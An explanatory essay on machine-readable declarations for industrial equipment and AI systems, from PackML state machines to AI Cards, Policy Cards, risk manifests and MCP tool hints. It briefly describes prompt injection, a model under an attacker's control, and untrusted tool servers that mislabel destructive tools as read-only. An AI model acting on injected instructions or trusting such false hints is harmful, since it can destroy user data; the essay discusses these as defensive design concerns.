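# Machine-readable declarations of AI system behaviour and what they can certify about learned components

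## Industrial self-descriptions and the basic terms

A machine-readable declaration is a structured file, in a published format, in which a system's provider states facts or rules about the system so that software can read and check them. Makers of factory equipment already supply such files. An engineer can load the file for an unfamiliar mixer into the plant's control system, which then has the mixer's commands, settings, limits and current state in a form it can use. Under several proposals, companies that deploy AI systems would also supply such files.

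These proposals face a difficulty that a mixer's manufacturer mostly avoids. Somebody wrote the mixer's control program and can check the file against it. In a modern AI system, training on data produces the part that makes decisions, which is a large set of numbers with no readable rules. It is an open question what evidence could support a declaration about such a part, and the answer differs for each line of the declaration. The industrial files are a good place to begin, partly because they work and partly because they contain less than newcomers tend to expect.

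### Three industrial formats

The Asset Administration Shell is the broadest of the industrial formats. IDTA's *Specification of the Asset Administration Shell* (2026), from the Industrial Digital Twin Association in Germany, defines it as a "standardized digital representation of an asset". An asset can be almost anything of value that an organisation owns or has in its care, such as a machine, a batch of raw material or a software licence. The shell is mainly a container for submodels, each of which represents one aspect of the asset. The association publishes submodel templates so that, for example, two pump makers fill in the same fields under the same names. Plattform Industrie 4.0's *Generic Frame for Technical Data for Industrial Equipment in Manufacturing* (2020) is one such template. IDTA's *Control Component Instance* (2025) is another, for control components, which can be physical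 machines or blocks of software. The catalogue now also covers AI models.

A submodel consists mostly of properties and operations. A property is a defined characteristic, such as maximum temperature. Its definition comes from a shared dictionary, and the manufacturer supplies the value for a particular product. An operation is a function, with a name and a list of parameters, that other software can call. A maximum temperature is a weak claim without a stated use, so the manufacturer can also attach a qualifier that restricts a value to a certain period or use.

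A Module Type Package (MTP) has a narrower purpose, which is to let the operator of a chemical or pharmaceutical plant connect a ready-made process module, such as a stirred tank with its own controller, to the plant's control system without custom programming. *Module Type Package*, an introduction by the software vendor Semodia, compares it to the driver file for a new PC peripheral. The file lists the module's services, such as mixing liquids, and one or more procedures for performing each service, such as slow, fast or cold mixing. *A Mapping Approach to Convert MTPs into a Capability and Skill Ontology* (Köcher, Beers and Fay, 2022) translates the format into an ontology. It distinguishes configuration parameters, which are set before the module goes into service, from procedure parameters, which change with the recipe and must be written before every run. The file also describes the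 module's sensors, actuators and operator screens, and gives the location of each variable on the module's server for OPC UA, a communication protocol common in factories.

The package describes a type of module. It leaves out whatever differs between units, such as a network address, and IDTA's *Inclusion of Module Type Package (MTP) Data into Asset Administration Shell* (2023) provides a separate record for that. The format is in use and still changing. Weber's *PROFIBUS & PROFINET International publishes MTP Specification 2.0* announced the current version in January 2026. Before the release, six suppliers jointly tested five control systems and six modules to see whether each could import and run the others' files, according to PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *MTP*.

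PackML, short for Packaging Machine Language, describes what a machine is doing at the moment. Manufacturers and machine builders developed it because every supplier's machine used to come with its own custom interface, which made joining them into one line a great deal of work, according to the OPC Foundation's *PackML Overview*. The reference text, ISA's technical report *Machine and Unit States* (2015), defines types of machine state, control modes and a minimum set of named data fields for monitoring performance. PackML is an example of a finite-state machine, a model with a fixed number of states and a rule giving the next state for each input. The OPC Foundation has translated PackML into OPC UA, the protocol it maintains. In OPC UA generally, publishing the lists of a state machine's available states and transitions is optional. For PackML, the OPC Foundation's *StateMachines Overview*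 makes both lists compulsory, so that any client program connecting to the machine can find out what the machine can do next.

### One cycle, with a stop and an abort

A bottle filler in the Stopped state has power, is stationary, and has working communications. A Reset command moves it to Resetting, where it tries to clear any standing errors. If that succeeds, it moves to Idle. A Start command moves it from Idle to Starting. Once the start-up steps are complete, it moves to Execute without a further command and fills bottles.

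If the labelling machine downstream jams, the cause is outside the filler, so the filler goes through Suspending to Suspended. It returns through Unsuspending when the jam has cleared, typically without an operator. If the filler runs low on caps, the cause is internal, and it goes through Holding to Held. The two pauses look alike to someone standing next to the machine, but the OPC Foundation's *PackMLExecuteStateMachineType* defines them as separate states, so a line manager can find out afterwards which machine caused the delay. When the filler has filled the number of bottles the job requires, it passes through Completing to Complete and waits there for the next Reset.

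The state names follow a pattern. CODESYS's *OMAC PackML State Machine* explains that the machine carries out steps in an "acting" state, such as Holding, and that in a "wait" state, such as Held, it has finished those steps and is waiting for an event. The Execute state counts as both.

A Stop command works from anywhere in the running cycle. The filler enters Stopping, comes to a controlled halt and ends in Stopped, and a Reset starts the cycle again, as the OPC Foundation's *PackMLMachineStateMachineType* describes. An Abort command or a machine fault can trigger an abort at any time. The filler then enters Aborting, makes a rapid safe stop and ends in Aborted. According to the OPC Foundation's *PackMLBaseStateMachineType*, it can leave Aborted only after someone corrects the fault by hand and then sends an explicit Clear command. The filler then goes through Clearing to Stopped, and Reset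 works again only once it gets there.

Pressing the emergency stop button trips the machine through its safety system and also signals the state model to enter Aborting. A client program can therefore read the abort from the declared state, but the operator's safety does not depend on that declaration.

Schneider Electric's *Operation Modes* lists up to 17 states in the full model, but few machines offer all of them all the time. For instance, Suspended and Complete exist in the producing mode but not in the maintenance mode. A machine therefore has to publish its own lists, because the general standard gives only the largest set from which those lists can be drawn.

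### Why such files usually deserve trust

A machine builder could get the file wrong, or lie in it, but this is rare, or at least easy to discover, because engineers wrote the logic that the file describes. *Packaging Machine State*, from the controller manufacturer Beckhoff, documents a function block (a reusable unit of controller code) for each PackML state, with names such as PS_Starting, PS_Holding and PS_Aborting. The application programmer fills each block with the code that runs the machine in that state and the conditions for leaving it. An engineer who has both the file and the program can therefore match the declared transition from Held to Unholding to the code that performs it. The link is more direct with a Module Type Package, because the module's maker derives the file from the same automation project that produced the controller program.

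Software can do part of the comparison. *PLCverif*, a tool for programmable logic controllers (the small industrial computers that run most machines), translates a controller program into a graph of its steps and branches. The engineer states a requirement, for example in a special source-code comment asserting that the variables On and Off never have the same value at a given point. The tool then removes the parts of the program that cannot affect this requirement, which according to *PLCverif* (2022) does not change the result. Finally, it checks whether any violation is possible, not just whether one occurred in the runs that were tested.

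This kind of trust has limits. The comparison requires the program, which the buyer of a module often does not have; PROFIBUS & PROFINET International lists protection of the supplier's know-how among the format's advantages. The buyer then relies on the supplier or a test laboratory to have made the comparison. Some declared lines also have no counterpart in the code. Reading the program cannot confirm a maximum temperature, for example, which somebody had to measure or calculate. Even when the program is correct, the equipment can fail, for example if a valve sticks.

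### What the files leave out

Even when the file and the program agree completely, the file seldom contains the control algorithm. PackML maps a machine's internal states to a standard set, "hiding the details of the actual implementation of the unit's code" (OPC Foundation, *PackML Data Representation Model*). An engineer who reads the filler's PackML states can tell that it produces nothing in Held, but not at what cap level it will go to Holding or how the controller times the valves.

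According to PROCESS Worldwide's *Automatic code generation enables efficient module engineering*, most of the logic in a plant built with Module Type Packages stays inside the modules, and the control system above them only coordinates. Köcher and colleagues found that the Module Type Package file contains neither the state machine of a module's services nor the numbers that a control system must write to trigger a transition. In their example the number for Start is 4, and they had to take the encoding from other documentation and add it to their own model. *An Ontology-Based Capability Description of MTP Modules* (2023) notes that the standard leaves the design and naming of services to vendors, so two mixers may offer the same function under different names, and the plant engineer has to work out which names correspond.

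An Asset Administration Shell can hold more about behaviour, but usually by including another file. The association chose to embed each Module Type Package whole, as an "opaque" element, rather than translate its contents. IDTA's *Provision of Simulation Models* (2022) takes a similar approach to dynamic behaviour. A manufacturer can attach a simulation of a machine, as source code or in binary form, with entries on the model's type and how to use it. The submodel itself only outlines the model's content.

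Industrial self-descriptions deliberately omit how a module works, which is sensible for their purpose. The Open University explains in its teaching material on software that a module's contract covers what the module does and what must be true for it to do so, and that a developer who can rely on the contract need not know how the module works. Industrial files can follow the same principle because someone does know how the module works and could be asked.

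### A packaging line with two trained parts

Suppose a factory packs moulded plastic valve housings into cartons on a line whose machines all follow PackML. The factory adds an inspection system and a maintenance agent. In the inspection system, a camera photographs every part, a neural network trained on several thousand labelled photographs classifies each part as good or faulty from its photograph, and an air jet blows the faulty parts off the belt. The maintenance agent is a program that feeds the line's alarms, stop reasons and counts to a large language model and turns the model's replies into actions, in this case orders for spare parts and technicians' visits.

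The image classifier and the language model are learned components, meaning parts of a system whose input-output behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a programmer. An AI system is the learned component together with the ordinary code, tools, settings and data around it. The camera system also includes the software that crops the photograph, the score above which a part counts as faulty, and the control of the air jet. The agent also includes the written instructions sent to the language model with every request, the connection to the purchasing software, and any spending limit set there.

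Usage is less consistent outside manufacturing. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory and policy documents, and found that the boundary between "model" and "system" is often ambiguous. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, and that a system adds further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Where the boundary is drawn can determine who is held responsible. In a Chinese case they discuss, the court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with the developers rather than with the underlying model because components of the application had elicited the behaviour.

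An AI system's interface consists of the inputs it accepts, the outputs it gives and the actions it can take on request. Its operating limits are the conditions under which the provider allows people to use the system and says its claims about the system hold. For the classifier, these limits might be two types of housing, a maximum belt speed and specified lighting.

State is what a system retains from the past that affects what it does next. The classifier, as described, retains nothing from one photograph to the next. The agent retains the orders it has already placed and the log of recent alarms, among other things, and a changed line in that log may change its next order. A mode is a named state that programmers designed into the surrounding code, such as idle, running or stopped. PackML uses the terms differently. Its "mode" is a broad way of working, such as Producing or Maintenance,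 and its "state" is a step within a mode, such as Idle or Execute. Both are modes in the sense given here, because somebody chose and named them. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a specification on the controllability of AI systems, applies the idea of named states to AI. The agent's alarm log is also state, but nobody has divided its possible contents into a short list of named conditions.

The trained parts also change how useful some of the old PackML fields are. PackML includes a count of defective products, which the OPC Foundation defines as products *marked* as defective. On the new line, the classifier marks them. If it misses every cracked housing for a week, the count will still be correct under that definition, but it will be of little use for finding out how many housings had cracks.

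### Specifying, declaring, verifying, certifying

Specifying, declaring, verifying and certifying are different acts, but the words are often confused. The rule that a machine in Aborted stays there until someone sends Clear can illustrate all four. To specify is to write down what a machine has to do, as the PackML documents do for machines not yet built. To declare is to publish a statement about a particular system, as when the filler's maker ships a file that lists Clear as the only exit from Aborted. To verify is to check a claim against evidence, as when someone runs a tool like PLCverif on the filler's program. To certify is to vouch, on stated evidence and within a stated scope, that the claim is true.

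Any of these can happen without the others. A maker can declare the single exit without looking at the code, and an engineer can verify it without signing anything.

The international vocabulary ISO/IEC 17000 uses "declaration" and "certification" more strictly. Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces its definition of attestation as the issue of a statement that someone has demonstrated that a thing meets specified requirements. The vocabulary calls that statement a declaration when the provider issues it and a certification when an independent third party does. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) extends certification to "products, processes, systems or persons". A declaration in the ISO sense thus presupposes a demonstration, whereas a provider can fill in every field of a valid machine-readable file without having demonstrated any of it. Even in the ISO sense, according to the same entry,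 the assurance does not by itself amount to a contractual or legal guarantee.

The word "scope" causes more confusion than the others in the definition. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International is responsible for certifying Module Type Package products. A certificate of conformity with that standard would support the claim that a control system can import the file and run the module's services, but not the claim that the module mixes well.

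### The line's declaration

The factory's supplier now writes a declaration for the two AI systems. An extract might read as follows.

| Subject | Declared |
|---|---|
| Interface | The classifier takes one greyscale photograph per part and returns "accept" or "reject". |
| Operating limits | Claims about the classifier hold for housing types A and B, at up to 200 parts a minute, under the line's own lamps. |
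| State | The classifier retains nothing between photographs. The agent retains its open orders and the last seven days of alarms. |
| Modes | The agent can place orders in Producing and Maintenance, and cannot in Manual. |
| Faulty parts | In acceptance tests the classifier let through 4 of 2,000 cracked housings. |
| Spending | The agent must not commit more than €2,000 without a person's approval. |
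| Need | The agent must not order maintenance for which the machine data give no reason. |

Some of these entries are descriptive, meaning they cover what the system is or what it did in tests. The entries on spending and need are normative. They set out what the agent must not do, and they would still be rules even if the agent regularly broke them.

The entry on modes and the spending limit resemble a PackML transition, provided that ordinary code enforces them. One programmer can write the check into the purchasing software and another can read it. The figure for cracked housings comes from a test of particular parts on a particular day, but the supplier's customers care about the parts that come next month. No passage of code corresponds to the rule against needless maintenance, and two experienced technicians might disagree about whether the agent had broken it. All these entries appear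 in one file, in the same format and under the same supplier's name, which leaves open the question of which ones anyone could vouch for.

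## What proposed AI declarations contain

The packaging line's supplier chose the headings for its declaration itself. A factory that buys from ten suppliers would rather see the same headings in every file, and several groups have published formats for that purpose.

The fields in these formats fall into five groups: interface, operating limits, state, behaviour and provenance. Behaviour fields record how the system performed in tests, or how it must act. Provenance fields cover where the model and its training data came from and who is responsible for them. Most of the formats have a lot on provenance, less on limits and almost nothing on state. This gap matters because a control system uses the limits and state in an industrial file while the machine is running.

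### The formats and their purposes

The Industrial Digital Twin Association released three AI templates for the Asset Administration Shell on the same day in February 2025. *Artificial Intelligence Model Nameplate* (2025) describes a trained model, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment* (2025) covers deploying that model in a plant, and *Artificial Intelligence Dataset* (2025) describes the data. The three link to one another, so a program with the deployment file can follow a reference to the nameplate and then, if the developer has filled in the link, to the dataset. The nameplate is meant to help a company reuse models it has already trained and find the person responsible for each one.

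The EU's AI Act prompted two other formats. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) presents a one-page summary of a particular use of an AI system, with a more detailed machine-readable version behind it. The Act sets up a database of high-risk AI systems and requires its contents to be machine-readable. *AICat* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2025) provides a catalogue format for this database, extending the vocabulary that European open-data portals already use.

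*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file of rules that accompanies an AI agent and sets out what the agent may do, what it must refuse and when it must ask a person. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) argues for an "AI Risk Manifest", which it compares to the nutrition label on food. Both use JSON, a common text format for structured data.

Governments and the software industry have formats too. The Dutch government has a reporting standard in YAML, a text format similar to JSON but easier for people to read. NIST, the US standards institute, has drafted an outline for a standard on documenting models and datasets, but not whole systems. SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for software bills of materials, which list the components in a piece of software. CycloneDX has had fields for AI models since version 1.5 in 2023, and SPDX since version 3.0 in 2024.

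### Interface

The model nameplate has the clearest interface fields. The developer enters the kind of input (such as images), the size of each input dimension, and the size and meaning of each output dimension. An optional file can hold the preprocessing steps, such as cropping. For the packaging line's camera, the nameplate would show that the classifier takes one greyscale photograph of a certain width and height and returns one of two labels.

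The deployment template is looser, although it is the one an engineer would use to connect the model to a production line. Its input and output sections each hold one or more pieces of text, and the template defines only a placeholder entry for them. IDTA presents this as freedom for the user. It also means that two suppliers could both fill in the template correctly and describe the same photograph in ways that no program could match.

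None of the three templates has a list of actions, which is reasonable for a classifier but would be a serious omission for the maintenance agent. Policy Cards name actions, such as starting a payment, but only in the rules that permit or forbid them. The long worked example of a risk manifest, for software that helps recruiters sort résumés, records that customers reach the system through an API (a connection for other programs) but has no field for the format of requests or replies.

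Even a complete interface entry describes the form of an input but not its content. For example, a photograph of a shoe meets the camera's declared interface if it has the right number of pixels.

### Provenance

Almost every format covers provenance in the most detail. The nameplate has fields for the model file's location and type, the software framework and programming language with their versions, the learning method, and the training settings. If the developer further trained an existing model, the nameplate can identify that model and link to its nameplate. The dataset template records the number of examples and how the developer divided them. IDTA's example divides 4,647 items into 3,138 for training, 348 for validation (tuning during development) and 1,161 for the final test.

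The risk manifest adds a fingerprint of the model, a short code that is computed from the model file and changes if anyone alters it. It also lists the training sources, with their region and licence, and known gaps in the data. AI Cards list the system's components, with a version and a link to documentation for each. AICat records the provider, the deployer, the countries where the system is available and the datasets it uses.

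This group is so full because the company's records already include the framework, the starting model and the number of photographs. The camera's supplier can fill in every line in an afternoon.

The maintenance agent is harder to document, particularly if its supplier rents the language model from another company. Golpayegani and colleagues point out that the Act requires providers to document the models and data they take from others, and that much of this information is confidential. Even with a perfect provenance record, a buyer can predict little about how the classifier will judge the next cracked housing, because two models trained on the same photographs with the same settings can still disagree about a particular part.

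### Behaviour in tests

The nameplate's section for training results defines one optional entry, for which IDTA's example value is the text "0.96848". The template does not specify what the number measures, or whether the developer obtained it on the training photographs or on photographs not used in training. IDTA left this open to give developers the "greatest possible freedom" in recording results, but this makes the number harder for readers to interpret. The deployment template usefully pairs each measured processing time with the hardware used, but its example time is also hard to interpret because it has no unit.

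The risk manifest is much better on this point. In the résumé example, Wasi and colleagues give the evaluation date and the test set's name, region and size (50,000 records), and state that the developer kept it separate from training. They then list the scores, including the drop in performance on unfamiliar data, and a reader who doubts a score at least knows which test to ask about.

Two details in the same example show how hard it is to make a declaration fully explicit. For gender, the file gives a measured difference of 0.04 and a threshold of 0.05. For age, it gives a selection-rate ratio of 0.82 and a threshold of 0.80. The first value passes because it is below its threshold and the second because it is above, but no separate field records the direction of the comparison, so a programmer has to know the two measures already. The file also gives a "prompt injection pass rate" of 0.93.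 Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a text so that the model follows them. The figure is presumably the share of such attacks that the system resisted, but it could also be read as the share that succeeded, which would be alarming.

AI Cards have a broader scope. One section charts qualities such as accuracy and robustness, and another summarises the likelihood and severity of harm to health, rights, society and the environment. The example is an invented tool that watches students through their webcams during online exams. Its provider has found that it may be less accurate for students with darker skin and raises more false alarms for students who wear glasses. The one-page card only summarises such findings, but the machine-readable version can hold the details. AI Cards are one of the few formats with an obvious place for known failure modes like these.

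### Operating limits

The three industrial AI templates have no field for the range of conditions in which a model works, which would correspond to the maximum temperature in a pump's file. They also have no field for the known ways in which a model fails.

The "boundary conditions" section of the dataset template comes closest to stating the conditions in which the classifier works. It covers the sensors that collected the data, the surroundings (such as air temperature and humidity) and whether the data are real or synthetic. These entries describe how the photographs were taken, so an engineer who reads "collected at 18 to 24 degrees" can only guess whether the classifier is unreliable at 30. The classifier may work well outside the recorded conditions, or it may fail within them because of something nobody recorded, such as a film of oil on the part.

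The deployment template has something close to a field for permitted use. Its diagram includes a required text field called "Usage", but the table that defines the fields omits it.

Wasi and colleagues record limitations as text. Their sample manifest, for a system that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first, has a "limitations" field with one entry: "not validated for pediatric patients". A doctor can understand this, but a program can only display it, unless a programmer has separately written a rule about age. If the manifest had a field for minimum patient age, set to 18, the program could compare it with the age in a patient's record. SPDX and CycloneDX also store limitations as text.

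The formats designed for the AI Act give intended use more structure. Golpayegani and colleagues describe it with five entries: the domain, the purpose, the AI's capability, who deploys it and who is subject to its results. Providers can then write permitted and excluded uses as formal statements in an existing language for permissions and prohibitions. AICat handles intended purpose the same way. A program could use such statements to find every system whose provider rules out use in schools. But the entries describe a type of use, so they would not help the camera's operator with a question about dim lamps.

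Golpayegani and colleagues showed AI Cards to 23 master's students in data protection and AI law, some of whom already held notable posts in industry or public bodies. The students' suggested additions included "limitations of the system".

Policy Cards can include numerical limits in the conditions of rules. One rule in Mavračić's banking example lets an agent make payments of up to 2,000 on its own. A maximum belt speed could be written the same way.

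### State

The bottle filler's file lists every state the machine can be in, and any program can query the current one. None of the AI formats provides a comparable list for an AI system.

The deployment template has a section for live monitoring, with optional entries for the model's current and average confidence, how long it has been running without a break, and the load on the hardware. The section also has three entries for drift. In ordinary usage, data drift means the inputs have changed since training, for example because the factory now uses a shinier plastic. Concept drift means the right answer for a given input has changed, perhaps because a customer now rejects scratches it used to tolerate. Performance drift means the results have got worse. The template does not specify how to calculate any of the three. Software can estimate data drift from the photographs alone, but it cannot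 measure performance drift on the line until somebody inspects a sample of housings by hand.

These readings help an operator see how the model is doing, but they do not cover what the system retains from the past, such as the maintenance agent's open orders, or include a named mode. The résumé manifest does contain one mode, a fallback in which the software stops ranking candidates and only summarises their texts. AI Cards have a section for changes the provider has planned, with their frequency and likely effects. This section covers a system that changes through retraining, but it would not help another program find out the system's current condition.

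The table sets the formats side by side.

| Format | Interface | Limits | Behaviour | State | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDTA: three AI templates | Kind and size of inputs, meaning of outputs | Only the conditions in which the data were collected | Training results as text, processing time | Live readings, no modes | Model file, software, data, contact |
| Golpayegani and colleagues: AI Cards | Users' control over outputs | Intended and excluded uses | Quality scores, risks | Planned changes | Components, provider, developer |
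| Golpayegani and colleagues: AICat | Input and output data | Intended purpose | None | None | Provider, deployer, countries, data, models |
| Mavračić: Policy Cards | Actions named in rules | Conditions in rules | Rules, duties, targets | None | Owner, version, references |
| Wasi and colleagues: risk manifest | Type of access | Limitations and prohibited uses as text | Test scores with test set | One fallback mode | Fingerprint, training sources, audits |

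AICat's empty cells are for the system's logic and its instructions for use, both of which the Act requires to be registered. Golpayegani and colleagues left out these entries because they are descriptive prose and no guidelines exist for breaking them into fields. A catalogue needs short values that a program can sort, such as the name of a country, rather than an account of how a system decides.

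### Statements of fact and statements of duty

Mavračić observes that earlier documents for AI models, such as model cards, are descriptive, and proposes Policy Cards as a normative addition. Two agents built on the same language model could have different cards and different duties.

A line that reports a test result needs different evidence from a line that sets a limit. If the camera's supplier understates the number of cracked housings that the classifier missed, a record of the test would show that the line is false. The maintenance agent's spending limit is a rule and cannot be false in that way, so a buyer needs to know what stops the agent from spending €3,000 without approval, or who would notice if it did.

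Many files contain both descriptive and normative statements. The résumé manifest is mostly descriptive, but its list of prohibited uses is normative and binds the customer. A program that reads such a file has to identify who must follow each rule as well as what the rule requires.

A Policy Card has ten sections, covering information about the card itself, its scope, the laws and policies that apply, the rules, duties that always hold (such as telling a user about fees), monitoring, performance targets, how to change the card, links to regulatory frameworks, and references to other documents. The rules are the core of the card. Each has the form *subject, action, resource, condition, effect*, and the effect must be allow, deny or require escalation, which means asking a person.

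Mavračić prints three rules for a banking agent that makes payments. In slightly shortened form, they are:

- **Allow** the payment if the customer has passed the identity check, the risk score is below 0.70, the device is trusted, there is no sanctions match, the amount is at most 2,000 and the payee is not new.
- **Require escalation** if the risk score is 0.70 or more, the device is not trusted, the customer's location does not match, the payee partly matches a screening list, or the payee is new and the amount is at least 1,000.
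- **Deny** the payment if the customer has not passed the identity check, there is a sanctions match, or there are signs of a criminal account or of tampering.

These rules are far more precise than a sentence about limitations, which makes it possible to find mistakes in them. For example, none of the three rules covers a payment of 500 to a new payee when everything else is in order. The first does not apply because the payee is new, and the second does not apply because the amount is below 1,000. The rules also conflict on a payment of 500 to a familiar payee when the customer's location does not match, because the first rule allows it and the second requires escalation.

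None of the automatic checks that Mavračić lists would reveal these cases, though the full card may contain another rule or a default that settles them. The card's validator checks that all ten sections are present, that every effect is one of the three permitted words, that the card does not expire before it starts, and that the system keeps its logs at least as long as the interval between reviews. The schema treats the condition as plain text, so a misspelled variable name would apparently pass. Mavračić leaves an exact semantics for the rules to future work and suggests translating cards into policy languages that already have enforcement software.

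His second example, an assistant that sorts patients by urgency, has a different problem. One rule lets it propose a routine category if, among other things, the risk level is below 0.6 and its confidence is at least 0.8. Software can compare those numbers exactly, but they presumably come from a trained model. If the model is confidently wrong about a patient, the assistant can follow the rule and still propose a routine category for an urgent case. The rule also depends on the software between the assistant and the action to enforce it.

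### A declaration for the camera

The following declaration for the packaging line's camera combines elements of all these formats. Parsing a line means reading it and confirming that it has the right form, while checking it means comparing it with something outside the file.

| Group | Declared line | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Fingerprint of the model file | Check, by computing it again from the installed file |
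| Provenance | Trained on 6,200 labelled photographs from this line | Parse only |
| Interface | Takes one greyscale photograph, 1,024 by 1,024 pixels | Check, for every photograph |
| Interface | Returns "accept" or "reject" | Check, for every result |
| Limits | Housing types A and B | Check, if the line's controller reports the current job |
| Limits | At most 200 parts a minute | Check, against the controller's speed reading |
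| Limits | Lamps clean and undamaged | Parse only |
| Behaviour | Missed 4 of 2,000 cracked housings in acceptance tests | Parse, and compare with the buyer's requirement |
| Behaviour | More likely to miss hairline cracks on oily parts | Parse only |
| State | Retains nothing between photographs | Parse only |
| Rule | Must not accept parts while the lamp-fault signal is on | Check, from the line's log |

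The lines that software can check concern files, signals and measurements that ordinary code handles. Software can parse nearly all the lines about how well the trained component does its job, but it can't check whether they are true.

A supplier can sometimes move a line from one group to the other by rewriting it. "Lamps clean and undamaged" could become "average brightness of the white reference patch between 180 and 210", which is easier to check because the camera's software can measure it before every photograph. But somebody then has to show that the classifier works within that range and that brightness is what matters. The new line also covers less than the old one, since a cracked lamp might leave the average unchanged but cast a thin shadow that looks like a fault.

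The buyer's software can check the test result only in part. It can calculate that 4 in 2,000 is 0.2 per cent and reject any camera above 0.5 per cent, but the file does not show whether the test took place or whether the supplier picked 2,000 easy housings. If the supplier also hands over the test photographs, the buyer can run the classifier on them again. Wasi and colleagues intend a similar check for manifests, in which independent auditors repeat evaluations on the same test data. They accept that a digital signature guarantees only that nobody has altered the figures since signing.

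### The case for a common format

Wasi and colleagues' argument is mainly about cost. A company that sells one AI system in Europe, the United States, China and South-East Asia faces four sets of requirements and has to document the system repeatedly in different forms. The same system may also count as high-risk in one place and low-risk in another. Wasi and colleagues propose to standardise how companies record the evidence and to let each government keep its own thresholds. For example, governments may disagree on what fairness means. The manifest would record which definition the company used, for which groups, and the value it measured, and each regulator could then judge that value under its own law.

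The closest precedent for AI manifests is the software bill of materials, which spread without a treaty after a US executive order and later purchasing rules required it of suppliers. Wasi and colleagues expect manifests to spread in a similar way. They predict that large public buyers will start to demand them within one or two years, that the big cloud companies will settle on one format after about three, and that international standards bodies might ratify it after four or five. This forecast depends on the public buyers moving first.

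The software bill of materials is good evidence that a file format can spread through purchasing. It is weaker evidence that a manifest's contents would be reliable, because a bill of materials lists components, which someone who has the software can look for, while a manifest's most important lines describe behaviour. Wasi and colleagues concede a similar limit in another precedent they use, the information-security standard ISO 27001, which governs how a company runs its processes. A manifest would have to cover how a product behaves, and that can change on untested inputs.

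Mavračić wants a common file for a different reason, which applies even within one company. The rules for an AI agent are usually scattered across contracts, risk registers and process documents, and over time they stop matching what the engineers have installed. With a single versioned file, an auditor can see what changed between, say, March and April. The file also divides the work sensibly between compliance staff, who write the rules, and engineers, who only have to make the system follow them.

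One of two objections Wasi and colleagues discuss is that standards lag behind the technology. AI systems change so quickly that a format may be obsolete before companies adopt it, or may lock in a poor early choice. They reply that a format can consist of versioned modules, with a core that would change only every few years and extensions for particular fields that could change faster. The standard would specify what a company must demonstrate without prescribing how to build the system.

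This answers the objection as far as the file is concerned, though the measurements are a harder problem. Anyone can add a field for resistance to prompt injection, but two companies' figures will not be comparable until there is an agreed way to measure it. Wasi and colleagues call for public funding of evaluation methods because without it the manifest could become "compliance theater".

The other objection is that standards favour large incumbents, which have lawyers and compliance departments, over small firms. History partly supports this. As the paper acknowledges, standards have shut out smaller competitors where big firms captured the process or tied it to their own tools. The reply is that the present confusion already costs small firms more, relative to their size, and that free software for producing manifests would bring compliance costs close to zero.

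That seems right about the cost of writing the file, but less convincing about the cost of the evidence in it. The résumé example includes a test on 50,000 records, energy measurements, fairness results for several groups and a third party's audit report. A start-up would have to pay for all of these whichever format it used, and free software would not lower the auditor's fee. A regulator could reduce the burden by asking for less evidence from smaller or less risky systems, but then the files would be harder to compare.

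A more immediate obstacle is that there are now at least eight formats, or families of formats, meant to remedy fragmentation. A supplier might reasonably wait to see which one its customers ask for. Translation software could help with version numbers and fingerprints, which mean the same thing in every format. It could do much less with operating limits, because several formats record them as prose that the software could only copy.

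## Declared interfaces and operating limits

Some statements in a declaration can remain true regardless of what the learned component does, because ordinary code can block its requests before they take effect. For example, a spending limit in the purchasing software works even if the language model behind the agent is confused or under an attacker's control. This makes the interface the easiest part of a declaration to support. Operating limits are harder to support because checking some of them requires another learned component.

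### Device descriptions

The World Wide Web Consortium's *Web of Things (WoT) Thing Description 1.1* (2023) defines a general format for describing what other programs can do with a device. It sorts these interactions into properties, actions and events. In its lamp example, the property is the lamp's status, the action toggles the lamp, and the event is a warning that the lamp has overheated. The file also gives the network address for each interaction and states the login method, even when there is none.

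Two flags describe the effect of an action. "Safe" means that calling the action changes no internal state. "Idempotent" means that a program can repeat the call with the same input and get the same result. Toggling a lamp is neither, because it changes the lamp's state and a second call undoes the first. A "switch off" action would be idempotent but not safe. If a reply gets lost, a controller can send "switch off" again, but it has to read the lamp's status before repeating "toggle". If the maker leaves a flag out, other programs assume it is false.

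"Safe" is a slightly misleading word here. A camera's maker could correctly flag an action as safe if it changes nothing inside the camera, even when the action is taking a photograph in a changing room and sending it to whoever asked.

The flags are the maker's claims, and a program cannot confirm them from the file. The data schemas are more immediately useful, because software can check each request against the types and ranges they give. WebThings, a smart-home platform with a similar format, describes a lamp with a "fade" action whose level must be a whole number from 0 to 100. Ordinary code can accept 40 and refuse 140, 40.5 or "bright". The same entry requires a duration of at least 0 milliseconds but sets no maximum, so a request to fade the lamp over ten years would pass.

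### Tool annotations and agent cards

Language models reach other software mainly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its development kits had passed 400 million downloads a month by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). A server offers tools for tasks such as searching emails or deleting a file. The client, the application that runs the language model, calls these tools. Under the MCP specification, each tool has a name, a prose description and an input schema. It can also have an output schema and four hints about its behaviour.

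| Hint | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing in its environment | False |
| Destructive | Its changes may delete or overwrite things, not only add to them | True |
| Idempotent | A repeat call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | True |

The defaults describe the worst case, so a client should treat a tool without hints as one that might delete files and contact unknown outside parties.

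Hints from an untrusted server need the same caution, and the specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted. Such a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, raised this problem when the maintainers first discussed the hints, asking how a client could use a flag it could not trust. They left each client to decide how much weight to give the hints. In practice, most clients treat the user's decision to install a server as enough reason to trust it.

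An untrusted hint can still be useful. If an unknown server marks its own tool as destructive, the client loses little by believing it and asking the user for confirmation. Trust matters when a hint would relax a check, as "read-only" does when it lets the client skip the confirmation. The maintainers similarly distinguish hints from contracts. They argue that if an annotation is useful only when it is true, the software that grants permissions or runs the tool should provide the guarantee. For example, they recommend network controls or a sandbox (a closed environment for running programs) to stop a tool from sending data out.

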